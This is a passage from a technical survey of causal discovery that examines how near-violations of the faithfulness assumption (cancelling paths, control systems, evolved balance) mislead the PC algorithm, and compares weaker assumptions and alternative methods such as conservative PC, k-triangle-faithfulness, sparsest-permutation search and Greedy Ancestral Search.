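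In complete graphs, the violating share falls in proportion to λ once λ is small enough, which is the best possible rate. This is because the surface for each conditional independence is smooth. Lin and colleagues confirmed this with computer algebra for every conditional independence in complete graphs with up to six variables, 240 of them in the largest graph. Draisma (2018), in *Partial correlation hypersurfaces in Gaussian graphical models*, proved it for any number of variables and for unequal noise variances.

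Dense graphs are still difficult. If each of the 11,520 tubes of a complete graph on ten variables fills a share of order λ, their union can remain close to the whole cube until λ is near 1/10,000. In the simulations with ten variables, the results at λ = 0.001 were still very different from the limit, in which the complete graph does better than the chain. Lowering the threshold can thus fail to help either because singular points slow the decline in the tubes' volume or because there are so many tubes that their union stays large even as each one shrinks quickly.

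Even for a smooth surface, the tube's volume depends on a constant C. For X₁ and X₂ given X₃ in the complete graph on three variables, Lin and colleagues report C as about 5.48, but that is the value of an integral that their formula divides by 4, so C is about 1.37. At λ = 0.01, the tube fills about 1.4% of the cube, only slightly more than a flat strip would.

### Singular surfaces in PC's own tests

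Lin and colleagues also classified every partial correlation that is not identically zero in the graphs with four variables. Of 965 cases, 780 have the pair (1, 1), 168 have (1, 2) and 16 have (1, 3). Most of the surfaces that PC meets in small graphs are thus fairly harmless, but the range of the coefficients can affect the result. Suppose X₁ and X₂ both cause X₃, and X₂ and X₃ both cause X₄. The partial correlation of X₁ and X₃ given X₄ is zero when

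a₁₃(1 + a₂₄² + a₂₃a₂₄a₃₄) = 0.

With coefficients between −1 and 1, the expression in brackets is always positive, so the only surface is the plane where the arrow X₁ → X₃ is missing. With a wider range, the expression can be zero, for example when a₂₃ = −2 and a₂₄ = a₃₄ = 1. A second surface then crosses the plane, and the pair changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2). Allowing stronger arrows creates a new way for PC to lose a strong edge. PC performs this test because X₄ is still a neighbour of X₁ when PC starts conditioning on single variables.

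Draisma gives a condition under which this cannot happen. If there is an arrow from X to Y, and also from X to every descendant of Y in the conditioning set, then the surface for X and Y is smooth. The proof shows that if all the derivatives of the polynomial were zero at some point, the determinant of a certain covariance matrix would also be zero there. That determinant is always positive when every variable has noise, so no such point exists.

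He suggests that PC might therefore first try conditioning sets made up of common neighbours of X and Y. If all the edges that PC still has among these variables are real, the condition holds, and the region in which PC would wrongly delete the edge shrinks in proportion to λ. But he notes that common neighbours often don't separate two variables that really are non-adjacent, and that many of the remaining edges are false early in the search.

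### When a small correlation is welcome

The single exception among the 965 cases has ℓ = 1/2. In this case, X₁ and X₂ both cause X₃, X₃ causes X₄, and the conditioning variable is X₄. Lin and colleagues call this graph tripartite because its variables form three successive levels. The numerator of the partial correlation of X₁ and X₂ given X₄ is a₁₃a₂₃a₃₄², so the coefficient a₃₄ appears twice as a factor. The tube fills at least 4√λ − 3λ + λ ln λ of the cube, which is at least 32% at λ = 0.01. Because ℓ = 1/2, reducing this share tenfold requires a λ about 100 times smaller and a sample about 10,000 times larger. PC avoids this problem in this graph because it finds X₁ and X₂ independent before it conditions on anything.

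In epidemiology, a thick tube of this kind can be desirable. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an exposure X₁ affects a disease X₂. If she stratifies her data by a common effect of the two, she creates a correlation between them called collider bias. The volume of the tube is the probability that this bias is at most λ. Stratifying by X₃ keeps the bias within 0.01 in only about 6% of draws, compared with at least 32% for X₄, an effect of X₃.

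Epidemiologists had long believed that collider bias tends to weaken along longer paths. Lin and colleagues restated this belief as an inequality between tube volumes, confirmed it by simulation in two larger tripartite graphs and proved it for small λ in several cases. Draisma showed that the belief does not hold for every choice of coefficients. In his example, X₁ and X₂ affect X₃ and X₄, and X₅ is further downstream. The coefficients to X₃ and X₄ are −3 and −2 from X₁, and 8 and 10 from X₂. The coefficients to X₅ are 2 from X₃ and 0 from X₄. The bias is then about 0.93 when conditioning on X₅ and 0.92 when conditioning on X₃ and X₄. The belief can therefore hold only for typical coefficients, and which coefficients are typical depends on the prior.

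It is harder to decide whether to condition on a variable that is both a confounder and a collider. In the "bow-tie" graph, X₃ causes both the exposure X₄ and the disease X₅, so not conditioning on it biases the estimate. But X₃ is also a common effect of X₁, which affects the exposure, and X₂, which affects the disease. If X₁ and X₂ are unmeasured, conditioning on X₃ removes one bias and introduces another. The bias after conditioning has a numerator with four factors, a₁₃a₁₄a₂₃a₂₅, and is at most 0.01 in at least 32% of draws. Without conditioning, the numerator is a sum over several paths and its surface has the pair (1, 1), so the probability of a bias below λ falls in proportion to λ. For small λ, the bias is therefore more likely to stay within λ if the researcher conditions on X₃.

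## Are real systems like random draws of parameters?

The shares of random models that nearly violate faithfulness were calculated for coefficients that are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The classical defence of faithfulness, that exact violations have probability zero, requires only that the parameters have a joint density. But evolution and engineering do not draw parameters at random, and both can favour values whose effects cancel.

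### How the results depend on the prior

A ten-variable tree violates 0.01-strong-faithfulness whenever one of its nine coefficients is below 0.01 in absolute value. With uniform coefficients, this happens in about 9% of draws. If each absolute value is instead the square of a uniform random number between 0 and 1, weak arrows are more common. A coefficient is then below 0.01 whenever the uniform number is below 0.1, and 61% of draws violate the condition. If each absolute value is the square root of a uniform number, strong arrows are more common and only 0.09% of draws violate it.

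However, paths made of strong arrows can still cancel. In the complete graph on three variables, the covariance of X₁ and X₃ is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃. With uniform coefficients, it is within 0.01 of zero in about 1% of draws. If all three absolute values are uniform between 0.9 and 1 and the signs are random, the share rises to about 5%. If every coefficient is either 1 or −1, the two paths cancel completely in half of the draws. Moving probability from the centre of the cube toward its boundary therefore removes the near-violations caused by weak arrows, but putting too much near the corners can add cancellations.

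Dependence between the coefficients can matter even more. Suppose a₁₃ is normally distributed around −a₁₂a₂₃ with a standard deviation of 0.02. The coefficients still have a joint density, so exact cancellation has probability zero, but the covariance is within 0.01 of zero in 38% of draws. Whether a prior like this is realistic depends on how the system got its parameters.

### The case that faithfulness is typical

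Boeken and colleagues use topology, so they don't have to choose a prior. They prove that, for any acyclic graph and variables of almost any kind, the faithful distributions form an open and dense set. Openness means that every faithful distribution has some margin around it that contains only faithful distributions, and density means that every distribution in the space considered, faithful or not, has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it.

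The set is open because a graph has only finitely many d-connections and because limits in total variation distance preserve conditional independence (Lauritzen, 2024). To prove that the set is dense, Boeken and colleagues mix an unfaithful network with a faithful one on the same graph.

1. For each variable separately, use the faithful network's rule with probability ε and the unfaithful network's rule otherwise. The separate choices matter, because a single choice for the whole network would act as a hidden common cause and could break the Markov condition.
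2. For each d-connection, write conditional independence as an equation between probabilities and clear the denominators. The difference between the two sides is a polynomial in ε.
3. At ε = 1 the network is faithful, so the polynomial isn't zero everywhere and has only finitely many zeros. The variables are therefore dependent for every sufficiently small positive ε.
4. As ε goes to zero, the mixture approaches the unfaithful network, which therefore has faithful networks arbitrarily close to it.

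The faithful networks in the last step are near-violations. When ε is tiny, the mixture is faithful, but we could not distinguish it from the unfaithful network with a sample of ordinary size.

Boeken and colleagues also prove versions for narrower classes. One is the class of networks whose rules belong to exponential families, which include the linear Gaussian and discrete models. Under regularity conditions, the faithful parameters in this class are open and dense, and the unfaithful ones have measure zero. Another is the class of networks with bounded densities that do not change too abruptly. All the results extend to networks with hidden variables if one requires faithfulness only among the observed variables, because any violation among them is also a violation in the full network.

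A consistent test of conditional independence exists for the class with bounded densities, so PC and FCI are consistent on an open and dense set of networks, though only pointwise.

### Why open and dense sets provide no fixed margin

An open and dense set can be very small. For example, we can list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 in a sequence and place an open interval of length 0.005 around the first, 0.0025 around the second, and so on, halving the length each time. The union of these intervals is open, and it is dense between 0 and 1 because every interval there, however short, contains a rational number. But the lengths add up to only 0.01, so a point drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has at least a 99% chance of lying outside the union.

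Boeken and colleagues make the same point with the Smith–Volterra–Cantor set, which contains no interval but has length 1/2. In linear Gaussian models, this problem does not arise for exact violations, because the faithful parameters have probability one under any density. Unrestricted networks have no standard measure, and Boeken and colleagues leave open whether faithfulness has probability one under particular ways of generating networks at random.

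Faithful distributions are also dense, so if any unfaithful distribution exists, there are faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. No fixed margin λ above zero therefore works for all faithful distributions. Boeken and colleagues conjecture that uniform consistency is possible beyond the Gaussian case under a generalised form of strong faithfulness.

*The three faces of faithfulness* distinguishes three uses of the assumption. Faithfulness links the distribution to the causal structure, allows fast algorithms to be reliable, and lets them reach the right answer with smaller samples. Boeken and colleagues' theorem supports the first use, but near-violations mainly threaten the third.

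The theorem also covers only acyclic graphs, and many systems that cancel disturbances work by feedback. Whether models with feedback are typically faithful remains open, because mixing two such networks might produce one outside the class.

### Control systems

A control system keeps some quantity near a target despite outside influences. Thermostats do this for room temperature, cruise control does it for a car's speed, and mammals do it for deep body temperature. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a simple version:

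dO/dt = k(R − P)
P = O + D

P is the controlled quantity, R the target, D the outside disturbance and O the controller's output. The gain k sets how fast the controller responds. Kennaway holds R at 0, sets k to 100 and lets D vary smoothly over about a second, while the controller settles in about 0.01 seconds. A run of 1,000 seconds gives these correlations:

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
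|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled quantity | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | no | −0.999 |

If PC treated the two small correlations as zero, it would delete both true links and keep an edge between the disturbance and the output, which affect each other only through P.

The correlation between the output O and the controlled quantity P is exactly zero in the long run. With R = 0, P is proportional to the rate of change of O. Over any period, O times its rate of change integrates to half the change in O². If O stays bounded, so does this integral, and the average of the product goes to zero as the period grows. This holds for every positive k, so no fine-tuning is needed.

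The correlation between the disturbance D and the controlled quantity P is only approximately zero. Since D = P − O, and P and O are uncorrelated, the covariance of D and P equals the variance of P. Their correlation is therefore P's standard deviation divided by D's, or 1/23.2 in this run. A better controller would make it smaller. Kennaway considers correlations below about 0.05 indistinguishable from zero here, because the correlations between unrelated series of this length and smoothness have a standard deviation of 0.023. A run four times as long would halve that standard deviation, so the dependence would be detectable with more data.

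A single causal link can also produce zero correlation, without a second path to cancel it. The current through a capacitor is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage across it, so the two are uncorrelated even when the voltage causes the current. Mutual information, a more general measure than correlation, would detect the link if the voltage followed a regular wave. But Kennaway shows that mutual information also nearly vanishes if the voltage varies randomly and the samples are too far apart to trace its trajectory.

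Kennaway concludes that causal methods that require faithfulness cannot be applied to control systems. People can also act as controllers. Weinberger cites Cartwright (1999) and Hoover (2001), who argue that faithfulness is likely to fail when a policymaker tries to make two causal paths cancel. For example, a central bank that raises interest rates whenever demand grows too fast tends to remove the correlation between demand and inflation.

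### Evolved balance

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that natural selection makes balanced parameters common. She points out that rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet we meet them constantly because we don't pick numbers at random from the number line. Similarly, even if the strengths of organisms' internal processes once varied at random, organisms whose processes were badly balanced would have died early. Biologists study the survivors, whose parameters would be concentrated around the balanced values.

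Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes greatly with the tides and seasons. These slugs can seal off their mantle (the outer body wall), and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells together regulate sodium and potassium. She says internal and external salinity are therefore independent over the range the slugs normally encounter, even though external salinity affects the cells in several ways.

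The evidence she quotes supports a weaker claim. According to the passage, from a 1997 review by Berger and Kharazova, the concentrations of both ions in the muscle cells fall at low salinity and rise at high salinity. Those concentrations therefore do depend on the water outside, and the pumps maintain only the balance between the two ions. In general, selection stops reducing a dependence once it is too small to affect survival, so it should produce near-violations more often than exact ones.

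Andersen's argument does not require exact balance, because she holds that an apparent violation misleads an investigator just as much as a genuine one. She describes three ways in which data can hide a dependence that exists in the system:

- The imbalance between two effects can be smaller than the measurement error.
- The instrument can be too slow. If a process recovers from a disturbance within 50 milliseconds and the instrument samples every 500, it misses the recovery.
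- The instrument can sample an oscillating system once per cycle, so that it always records the same phase.

An investigator who knew the graph could design a measurement to avoid these problems, but the graph is what she is trying to find. Andersen therefore recommends that anyone studying such a system expect from the start that at least one independence will be misleading.

### Effects that average out

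*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) proposes a way for X and Y to look independent although X always affects Y, without two balanced paths or a regulator. In a nonlinear system that changes over time, the effect of X on Y can depend on a hidden state S. If the effect is positive in some states and negative in others, the positive and negative effects can cancel out in data collected over a long period.

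The paper illustrates this with predators, which suppress the growth of prey in one phase and, in the other, decline and let the prey recover. But fewer predators means faster prey growth in both phases, so the effect doesn't change sign. Rainfall is a clearer example, since it increases a harvest when the soil is dry and reduces it when the soil is waterlogged.

Suppose Y = 0.5X + noise in one state and Y = −0.5X + noise in the other, where X and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between X and Y is 0.45 in the first state and −0.45 in the second. The correlation in the combined data depends on how much time the system spends in each state.

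| Time in the two states | Combined correlation | Observations needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.09 | about 980 |
| 51% and 49% | 0.009 | about 98,000 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

This is a variant of the parity example in which the second switch is hidden. As in that example, the dependence reappears if one can record the state and condition on it.

The paper argues that the mechanism arises from the structure of the dynamics and needs no fine-tuning. The table supports only part of this. An effect that changes sign will usually be weaker in the combined data, but it becomes nearly undetectable only if the positive and negative contributions almost cancel. Unless some symmetry in the dynamics ensures this, the times spent in each state must happen to balance the contributions, just as the coefficients must in a linear model. The paper says that exact independence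 is rare and claims only that approximate independence may be relatively common. It presents no data, and its one theorem is about a different effect, in which X and a later value of Y become independent as the delay between them grows.

Adding time lags to the graph helps only partly, since the data still average over the hidden state. The paper instead recommends convergent cross mapping, which tests whether past values of one variable can be used to reconstruct the other. But critics have found that this method can fail when the data are noisy, the series is short, or both variables follow a shared cycle.

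### Does a cancellation survive a change of parameters?

Judea Pearl defends faithfulness by requiring distributions to be stable. His book *Causality* (2000), as quoted by Andersen, defines a model's distribution as stable if all its independencies would persist under any other choice of parameters for the same graph. An accidental cancellation fails this requirement, and data from a second population can expose it.

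In the earlier three-variable example, the paths contribute −0.39 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so detecting the correlation between X₁ and X₃ takes about 98,000 observations. If the 0.8 coefficient were 0.6 in another hospital, the correlation there would be −0.08, and about 1,200 observations would be enough to detect it.

This comparison does not work for Kennaway's controller, because its output and the controlled quantity P are uncorrelated whatever the gain k. Faster measurement can work instead, because the output changes over a short time step by −kP times the length of the step, so P predicts the next output given the current one. To detect this, an investigator would have to sample faster than the controller settles and measure P accurately, even though P varies only about 1/23 as much as the disturbance. Kennaway notes that one published method for systems with feedback comes with the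 opposite recommendation, to sample slowly enough for transient effects to disappear.

### Which violations can the data reveal?

Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, reply that some well-known counterexamples violate only a part of faithfulness that investigators can test. One example is a version of a case by Hesslow (1976), in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is also a risk factor.

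Suppose the two effects cancel exactly and an investigator has measured all four variables. Pills and thrombosis are then independent both unconditionally and given the chemical and pregnancy together. The first independence suggests that the chemical is a collider between pills and thrombosis, while the second suggests that it isn't. No graph is faithful to both, so the investigator can detect the violation. If she hasn't measured the chemical, the graph of the remaining three variables has a direct arrow from pills to thrombosis, and all three are adjacent. As in the earlier three-variable example, no independence test can then reveal the cancellation.

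Andersen notes that the graph for the slug's ion pumps is not a triangle of this kind and concludes that these methods would not detect the violation. This seems to get the result backwards, since triangles are the case in which violations are hard to detect. An investigator who had measured the activity of both pumps might well find a conflict. Kennaway's objection is stronger because the data in his examples are faithful to some graph, but never to the true one, so checking for conflicts would not reveal the violation.

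### Using the graph to choose experiments

A more modest defence is that an inferred graph need not be correct to be useful. As Andersen describes the practice, investigators use observational data to narrow a huge number of possible graphs to a few candidates, then choose interventions for which the candidates predict different results. A false arrow then takes one experiment to detect. In the three-variable example, PC infers X₃ → X₂, but intervening on X₃ would show that X₂ doesn't respond.

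False deletions are harder to correct this way. An investigator who tests only the links in her candidate graphs has no reason to test the missing link between X₁ and X₃. If the violation has excluded the true graph, her experiments may contradict every candidate without showing where the error is.

Background knowledge can make a missing correlation informative. If a disturbance has an obvious mechanism for affecting some quantity, but the quantity barely moves, Kennaway suggests looking for a control system and for whatever is changing to oppose the disturbance. Experiments on such systems can also mislead. Putting a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, which would puzzle anyone who didn't know about the thermostat.

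### How common are near-violations in real data?

None of these arguments includes a measurement of how often near-violations occur in real systems. Kennaway's results come from theory and simulation, and he leaves open how much control systems affect the analysis of gene expression and brain imaging data. Andersen gives a biological example without estimating how many systems resemble it, and Boeken and colleagues prove theorems about sets of distributions. Measuring how often near-violations occur would require systems whose graphs are already known from experiments, because when the graph is unknown, a near-violation looks the same as a missing edge.

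## Can weaker assumptions replace strong faithfulness?

Nobody knows how often near-violations occur in real systems, so methods that tolerate them would be safer. Researchers have proposed several. Some return no answer in doubtful cases, and the others need more computation, more knowledge of the graph, or data from several populations. These methods handle many near-violations well, but most still fail when a direct effect nearly cancels an indirect one among three variables.

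### Leaving doubtful colliders undecided

Once PC has found a set that separates X and Z, it uses only that set to decide whether Y is a collider in the triple X – Y – Z. Conservative PC tests whether X and Z are independent given each candidate set. It marks Y as a collider if all the separating sets omit Y, as a non-collider if all of them include Y, and the triple as ambiguous if only some of them include Y.

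Conservative PC helps with the earlier chain X → Y → Z with coefficients of 0.2, where PC often misses the correlation of 0.039 between X and Z and orients a false collider at Y. Conservative PC also tests X and Z given Y, and in nearly all of those cases it finds them independent again. Because Y is in one separating set, {Y}, but not in the other, the empty set, it marks the triple as ambiguous instead of orienting a collider.

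Conservative PC still needs adjacency-faithfulness to guarantee that its arrows are correct. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, point out that the extra caution loses no information when full faithfulness holds, because no triple is then ambiguous. They also cite a finding by Ramsey and his co-authors that conservative PC is more accurate than PC and not much slower.

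Sometimes the data cannot resolve the ambiguity. Spirtes and Zhang describe four variables in a loop, X – Y – Z – W – X, where Y is a collider between X and Z and W is not. The graph implies that X and Z are independent given W. Suppose a cancellation also makes them independent given Y. The triples X – Y – Z and X – W – Z are then both ambiguous, and a graph in which Y and W exchange roles also satisfies the Markov condition, so independence tests cannot distinguish it from the true graph.

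### Why triangles are the difficult case

Conservative PC does not help when a test deletes a true edge in a triangle, a set of three mutually adjacent variables. In the earlier three-variable cancellation, the tests fail to detect the correlation of 0.009 between X₁ and X₃ but show clear dependence given X₂. A real collider at X₂ would produce the same pattern, so the algorithm returns the false collider without marking it as ambiguous.

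A missing edge is easier to notice outside triangles. In the earlier example where the path X → Z → W → Y cancels the direct effect of X on Y, PC returns the chain X – Z – W – Y, which implies that X and Y are independent given Z. But conditioning on Z blocks the indirect path and leaves the direct effect, so an investigator who tests this implication will find the error.

Zhang and Spirtes proved a general version of this in 2008. Triangle-faithfulness requires only that the path through the third variable in a triangle never exactly cancels the direct arrow between the other two. If triangle-faithfulness, the Markov condition and minimality all hold, an investigator with perfect knowledge of the independencies can detect every violation of faithfulness.

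For finite samples, Spirtes and Zhang strengthen the condition to k-triangle-faithfulness. Let X, Y and Z form a triangle, and let e be the coefficient of the arrow between X and Z when all variables have variance 1. Then

|ρ(X, Z | S)| ≥ k |e|

for every set S that omits Y, if Y is a non-collider between X and Z, or for every set S that includes Y, if Y is a collider. These are the sets that leave the path through Y open, so that it could cancel the arrow. Like the k-Constraint, the condition allows weak arrows.

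The condition excludes far fewer models than strong faithfulness does. Trees, cycles of more than three variables and the bipartite graphs K(2, p−2) contain no triangles, so they satisfy it for every k, even though near-violations are very common in the larger bipartite graphs. Even in the complete graph on three variables, with coefficients drawn uniformly, the correlation of X₁ and X₃ is less than a tenth of the standardised direct coefficient in only about 2.5% of draws, whereas it is below 0.1 in more than 10%. Spirtes and Zhang do not settle whether the condition is likely to hold for reasonable values of k in graphs with many variables.

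### How the estimator avoids confident errors

Spirtes and Zhang base their algorithm on SGS, a slower predecessor of PC that tries every conditioning set. Their version treats each deleted edge as only apparently absent. It lists every way of resolving the ambiguous triples and tests whether each resulting graph satisfies the Markov condition. If any graph fails, it returns "Unknown" for every coefficient. If they all pass, it accepts the deletions, estimates a coefficient of zero for each missing edge, and runs a regression for each variable whose edges all have known directions.

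The algorithm also orients a triple X – Y – Z only when the partial correlation of X and Z given a set that includes Y differs by at least a margin L from their partial correlation given a set that omits Y. To see why the margin prevents errors, suppose that X, Y and Z form a triangle in which Y is a collider, and the algorithm has deleted the edge X – Z after a test that conditioned on a set S that includes Y.

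1. In a large sample, the test would have detected any substantial dependence, so |ρ(X, Z | S)| is probably below some small number ε.
2. By k-triangle-faithfulness, the coefficient e is then at most ε/k.
3. Let J be the smallest variance that any variable has given all the others. For a suitable set U that omits Y, the partial correlation of X and Z is at most |e|/√J, which is at most ε/(k√J).
4. Both partial correlations are therefore close to zero. Once the sample is large enough, their difference is clearly below L, and the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous instead of calling Y a non-collider.

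The probability of a false edge or a false arrow therefore goes to zero uniformly. Missing edges do not count as errors in this result. The probability that any reported coefficient is wrong by more than a given amount also goes to zero uniformly, because a graph missing an edge with a large coefficient would fail the Markov check, and missing an edge with a small coefficient causes only a small error.

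The guarantee can require very large samples. If k, J and L are all 0.1, ε must be about 0.003 for the argument to work, and detecting a correlation of that size takes more than 800,000 observations. A larger L reduces the risk of errors but leaves more triples undecided. With L at 0.1, the chain with coefficients of 0.2 stays ambiguous even with unlimited data, because its two partial correlations differ by only 0.039.

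The proof also assumes a fixed number of variables and no hidden common causes. It requires J to be above zero, which rules out exact copies. Requiring J to be above 0.01 would also rule out the earlier accurate thermometer example. The tests condition on larger sets than PC's tests do, so they have less power. Twenty ambiguous triples could produce over a million graphs to check. In a bipartite graph with many near-violations, the algorithm would often delete a true edge, fail its own check and report nothing.

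Spirtes and Zhang prove their results for linear Gaussian models. Wang and Spirtes later proposed a generalised condition for smooth non-Gaussian distributions, with an estimator that also returns no answer in some cases.

### Choosing the graph with the fewest arrows

An investigator can prefer the simplest graph that satisfies the Markov condition instead of leaving a case undecided. Raskutti and Uhler's sparsest-permutation method does this by going through the possible orders of the variables. For each order, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if they are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one. This gives the smallest graph that is compatible with the order and satisfies the Markov condition. The method then selects the order whose graph has the fewest arrows.

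It can succeed where PC fails. Consider a loop of four variables whose noise terms have variance 1:

X₁ = e₁
X₂ = 0.49X₁ + e₂
X₃ = X₁ + e₃
X₄ = X₂ + X₃ + e₄

X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.44, but their partial correlation given X₄ is about −0.006, which takes roughly 200,000 observations to detect. Every other dependence in the model has a correlation or partial correlation above 0.23. With 1,000 observations, PC will almost always delete the edge X₁ – X₂ and return X₁ – X₃ → X₄ ← X₂.

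That graph has only three arrows, but it implies that X₁ and X₂ are unconditionally independent, and their correlation of 0.44 rules this out. The sparsest-permutation method therefore never produces it. If the tests make only the one mistake, four of the 24 orders produce graphs with four arrows, all in the true equivalence class. The other orders produce graphs with at least five. An order that begins with X₁, X₄ and X₂ uses the false independence, but it then needs an extra arrow to account for the other dependences.

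The method works whenever the true graph has fewer arrows than every graph outside its equivalence class that satisfies the Markov condition. This can fail when the true graph is the complete graph on three variables. Chang and Taskin (2026), in *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability*, give an example with parameters that make X₂ and X₃ exactly independent. The true order requires three arrows, but the order X₂, X₃, X₁ requires only two, X₂ → X₁ ← X₃, so the method selects a false graph.

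The number of orders also grows quickly, to about 3.6 million for ten variables. Greedy versions therefore start from one order and move to others that do not increase the number of arrows. Chang and Taskin describe one by Solus and colleagues that reverses an arrow when this leaves the independencies unchanged, then deletes any unnecessary arrows. Even for a single order, tests for variables late in the order have less power because they condition on almost all the other variables.

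### Penalised likelihood and the return of near-violations

Van de Geer and Bühlmann avoid separate independence tests by scoring each graph on how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for each arrow. Near-cancellations still cause difficulty. In the three-variable example, the false collider fits almost as well as the true triangle and has one fewer arrow. The Bayesian information criterion, a common choice, subtracts ½ ln n from the log-likelihood for each arrow. With 1,000 observations, the third arrow improves the expected log-likelihood by only 0.04 but adds a penalty of 3.5. The improvement exceeds the penalty only after about 150,000 observations.

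Guarantees for such scores rely on a permutation beta-min condition. As Chang and Taskin state it for their Bayesian version, one regresses each variable on those before it, in every possible order, and every non-zero coefficient b must satisfy

b² ≥ C log p / n,

where C depends on the prior and on how close the variables are to being linearly dependent. With the prior settings from their simulations, C is at least 48, so with ten variables and 1,000 observations, every non-zero coefficient must exceed about 0.33.

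An ordinary beta-min condition concerns only the true coefficients, but this one also covers false orders. In the cancellation example, the smallest true coefficient is 0.39 in absolute value, but regressing X₃ on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 0.01. The condition covers every dependence that strong faithfulness covers. For any pair of variables and any conditioning set, some order begins with that set and continues with the pair, so the second variable of the pair is regressed on the first and the conditioning set. The first variable's coefficient is the pair's partial correlation multiplied by a ratio of standard deviations, so near-violations of faithfulness appear as small coefficients in false orders.

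The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The loop of four variables violates it because one false order gives a coefficient of about −0.007, but the sparsest-permutation method still finds the right class.

### Looking for dependence among several variables

Testing more variables together can remedy the problem of parity. Marx, Gretton and Mooij's 2-adjacency-faithfulness allows for cases like the earlier staircase light with two switches. It lets adjacent variables look independent on their own, as long as they are dependent once a suitable third variable is taken into account.

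The condition fails if three switches control the light, because even two switches together carry no information about whether it is on. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) allows up to k additional variables. Under its condition, if X and Y are d-connected given S, there is a set Z of at most k other variables such that X and Y are dependent given Z together with any subset of S. Ordinary dependence corresponds to k = 0, parity with two switches to k = 1 and parity with three switches to k = 2.

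Their algorithm looks for a variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that separates it from all the others in the graph. In one experiment, Y depended on three fair coin tosses and had a 90% chance of being 1 if exactly one toss was 1, and a 10% chance otherwise. This distribution is faithful, but each toss has a correlation of only −0.20 with Y, which takes about 190 observations to detect. The table shows the share of the true Markov blanket that each method recovered.

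| Method | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Grow and Shrink, a standard method | 28% | 100% |
| k = 0 | 28% | 100% |
| k = 1 | 78% | 100% |
| k = 2 | 100% | 100% |

Testing variables jointly can therefore also help with near-violations if the dependence is much stronger given the right variables. But the number of tests grows quickly. With 50 variables and k = 2, each pair has 1,128 possible sets of two additional variables. Each binary variable in the set also splits the data into smaller groups.

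Joint tests also do not show which way the arrows point in a parity relation. With two fair switches, the three graphs that make a different variable the effect of the other two all produce the same distribution, even if the relation is noisy.

### Making fewer tests

An unfaithful independence does no harm if the algorithm never tests it. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) presents Greedy Ancestral Search (GAS), which runs fewer tests by identifying early which variables come later in the causal order. If two variables are independent but become dependent given a third, the third must be a collider or a descendant of one. GAS then excludes it from many later conditioning sets.

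For p variables, GAS needs at most about p^(cs) tests, where c is a constant and s is the size of the largest group of variables that are all joined to one another by undirected edges in the equivalence class's graph. Earlier limits use the largest number of neighbours instead of s, which can be much larger. Franquesa Monés and colleagues also prove that any method based on independence tests needs at least 2^s − s − 1 tests. With fewer, some conditioning set within the group remains unused, and a graph missing one edge would give the same results on every test performed. For a complete graph on ten variables, the minimum is 1,013 tests. In such a graph, no choice of tests can avoid most of the surfaces near which violations occur.

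To show that GAS can succeed without faithfulness, Franquesa Monés and colleagues use four variables with arrows X₀ → X₁, X₀ → X₃, X₁ → X₃ and X₂ → X₃. They choose coefficients that make X₀ and X₁ independent given X₂ and X₃ together, which is the only violation of faithfulness. GAS finds that X₁ and X₂ are independent but become dependent given X₃, so it excludes X₃ and never runs the misleading test. But PC would not run that test either, because X₂ is no longer a neighbour of X₀ or X₁ when PC starts conditioning on pairs.

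A small change to the coefficients makes the two methods give different results. Suppose the coefficient is 0.31 for X₀ → X₁, 0.8 for X₀ → X₃ and X₁ → X₃, and 1 for X₂ → X₃, with noise of variance 1. X₀ and X₁ have a correlation of 0.30, but their partial correlation given X₃ alone is −0.007. With 1,000 observations, PC tests the pair given X₃ and usually deletes the true edge. GAS keeps the edge because it has already excluded X₃. Although this near-violation lies in a triangle, X₃ can be identified as the last variable because X₂ affects only X₃.

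Nothing similar helps in the three-variable cancellation. GAS finds that X₁ and X₃ are independent but become dependent given X₂, so it places X₂ last and makes the same error as PC.

Franquesa Monés and colleagues compared the methods on random linear Gaussian models with 50 variables, averaging over three runs. GAS was much faster than PC and the most accurate method on dense graphs, but PC was more accurate on sparse ones. On real measurements of noise from an aircraft wing section, with six variables, PC ran 104 different tests and GAS ran 46. But only PC correctly found that the angle of attack, which the experimenters had set, had no causes among the other variables. GAS wrongly identified the angle as an effect because of a dependence that appeared when it conditioned on the angle.

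### Restricting the graph to a forest

An investigator who knows the skeleton has no closed loops can rule out cancellation between paths. Gao, Wang and Aragam (2025) study this case in *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing*, using an assumption called c-strong tree-faithfulness. This assumption requires a dependence of at least c between adjacent variables, both unconditionally and given any one other variable, and between the two parents of a collider given the collider.

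The condition allows distant variables to be too weakly dependent to detect. The chain with coefficients of 0.2 satisfies it with c = 0.19, even though its ends are weakly dependent. In a forest, a non-collider between two variables separates them by itself, so one independence test conditional on the middle variable is enough to decide whether that variable is a collider.

Gao and colleagues prove that the sample size needed to learn a forest with d variables is of order

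n ≈ log d / c^α,

where α describes the difficulty of the independence tests. If the weakest dependence that a test can reliably detect with n observations is of order n^(−1/α), the same α appears in the formula. For Gaussian variables, α is 2. With 100 variables and c = 0.1, this gives about 460 observations, ignoring constants, and with c = 0.01 it gives about 46,000. A version of PC that conditions on at most one variable achieves this rate, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Weak arrows therefore remain a limit even when cancellation is impossible.

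### Combining several populations

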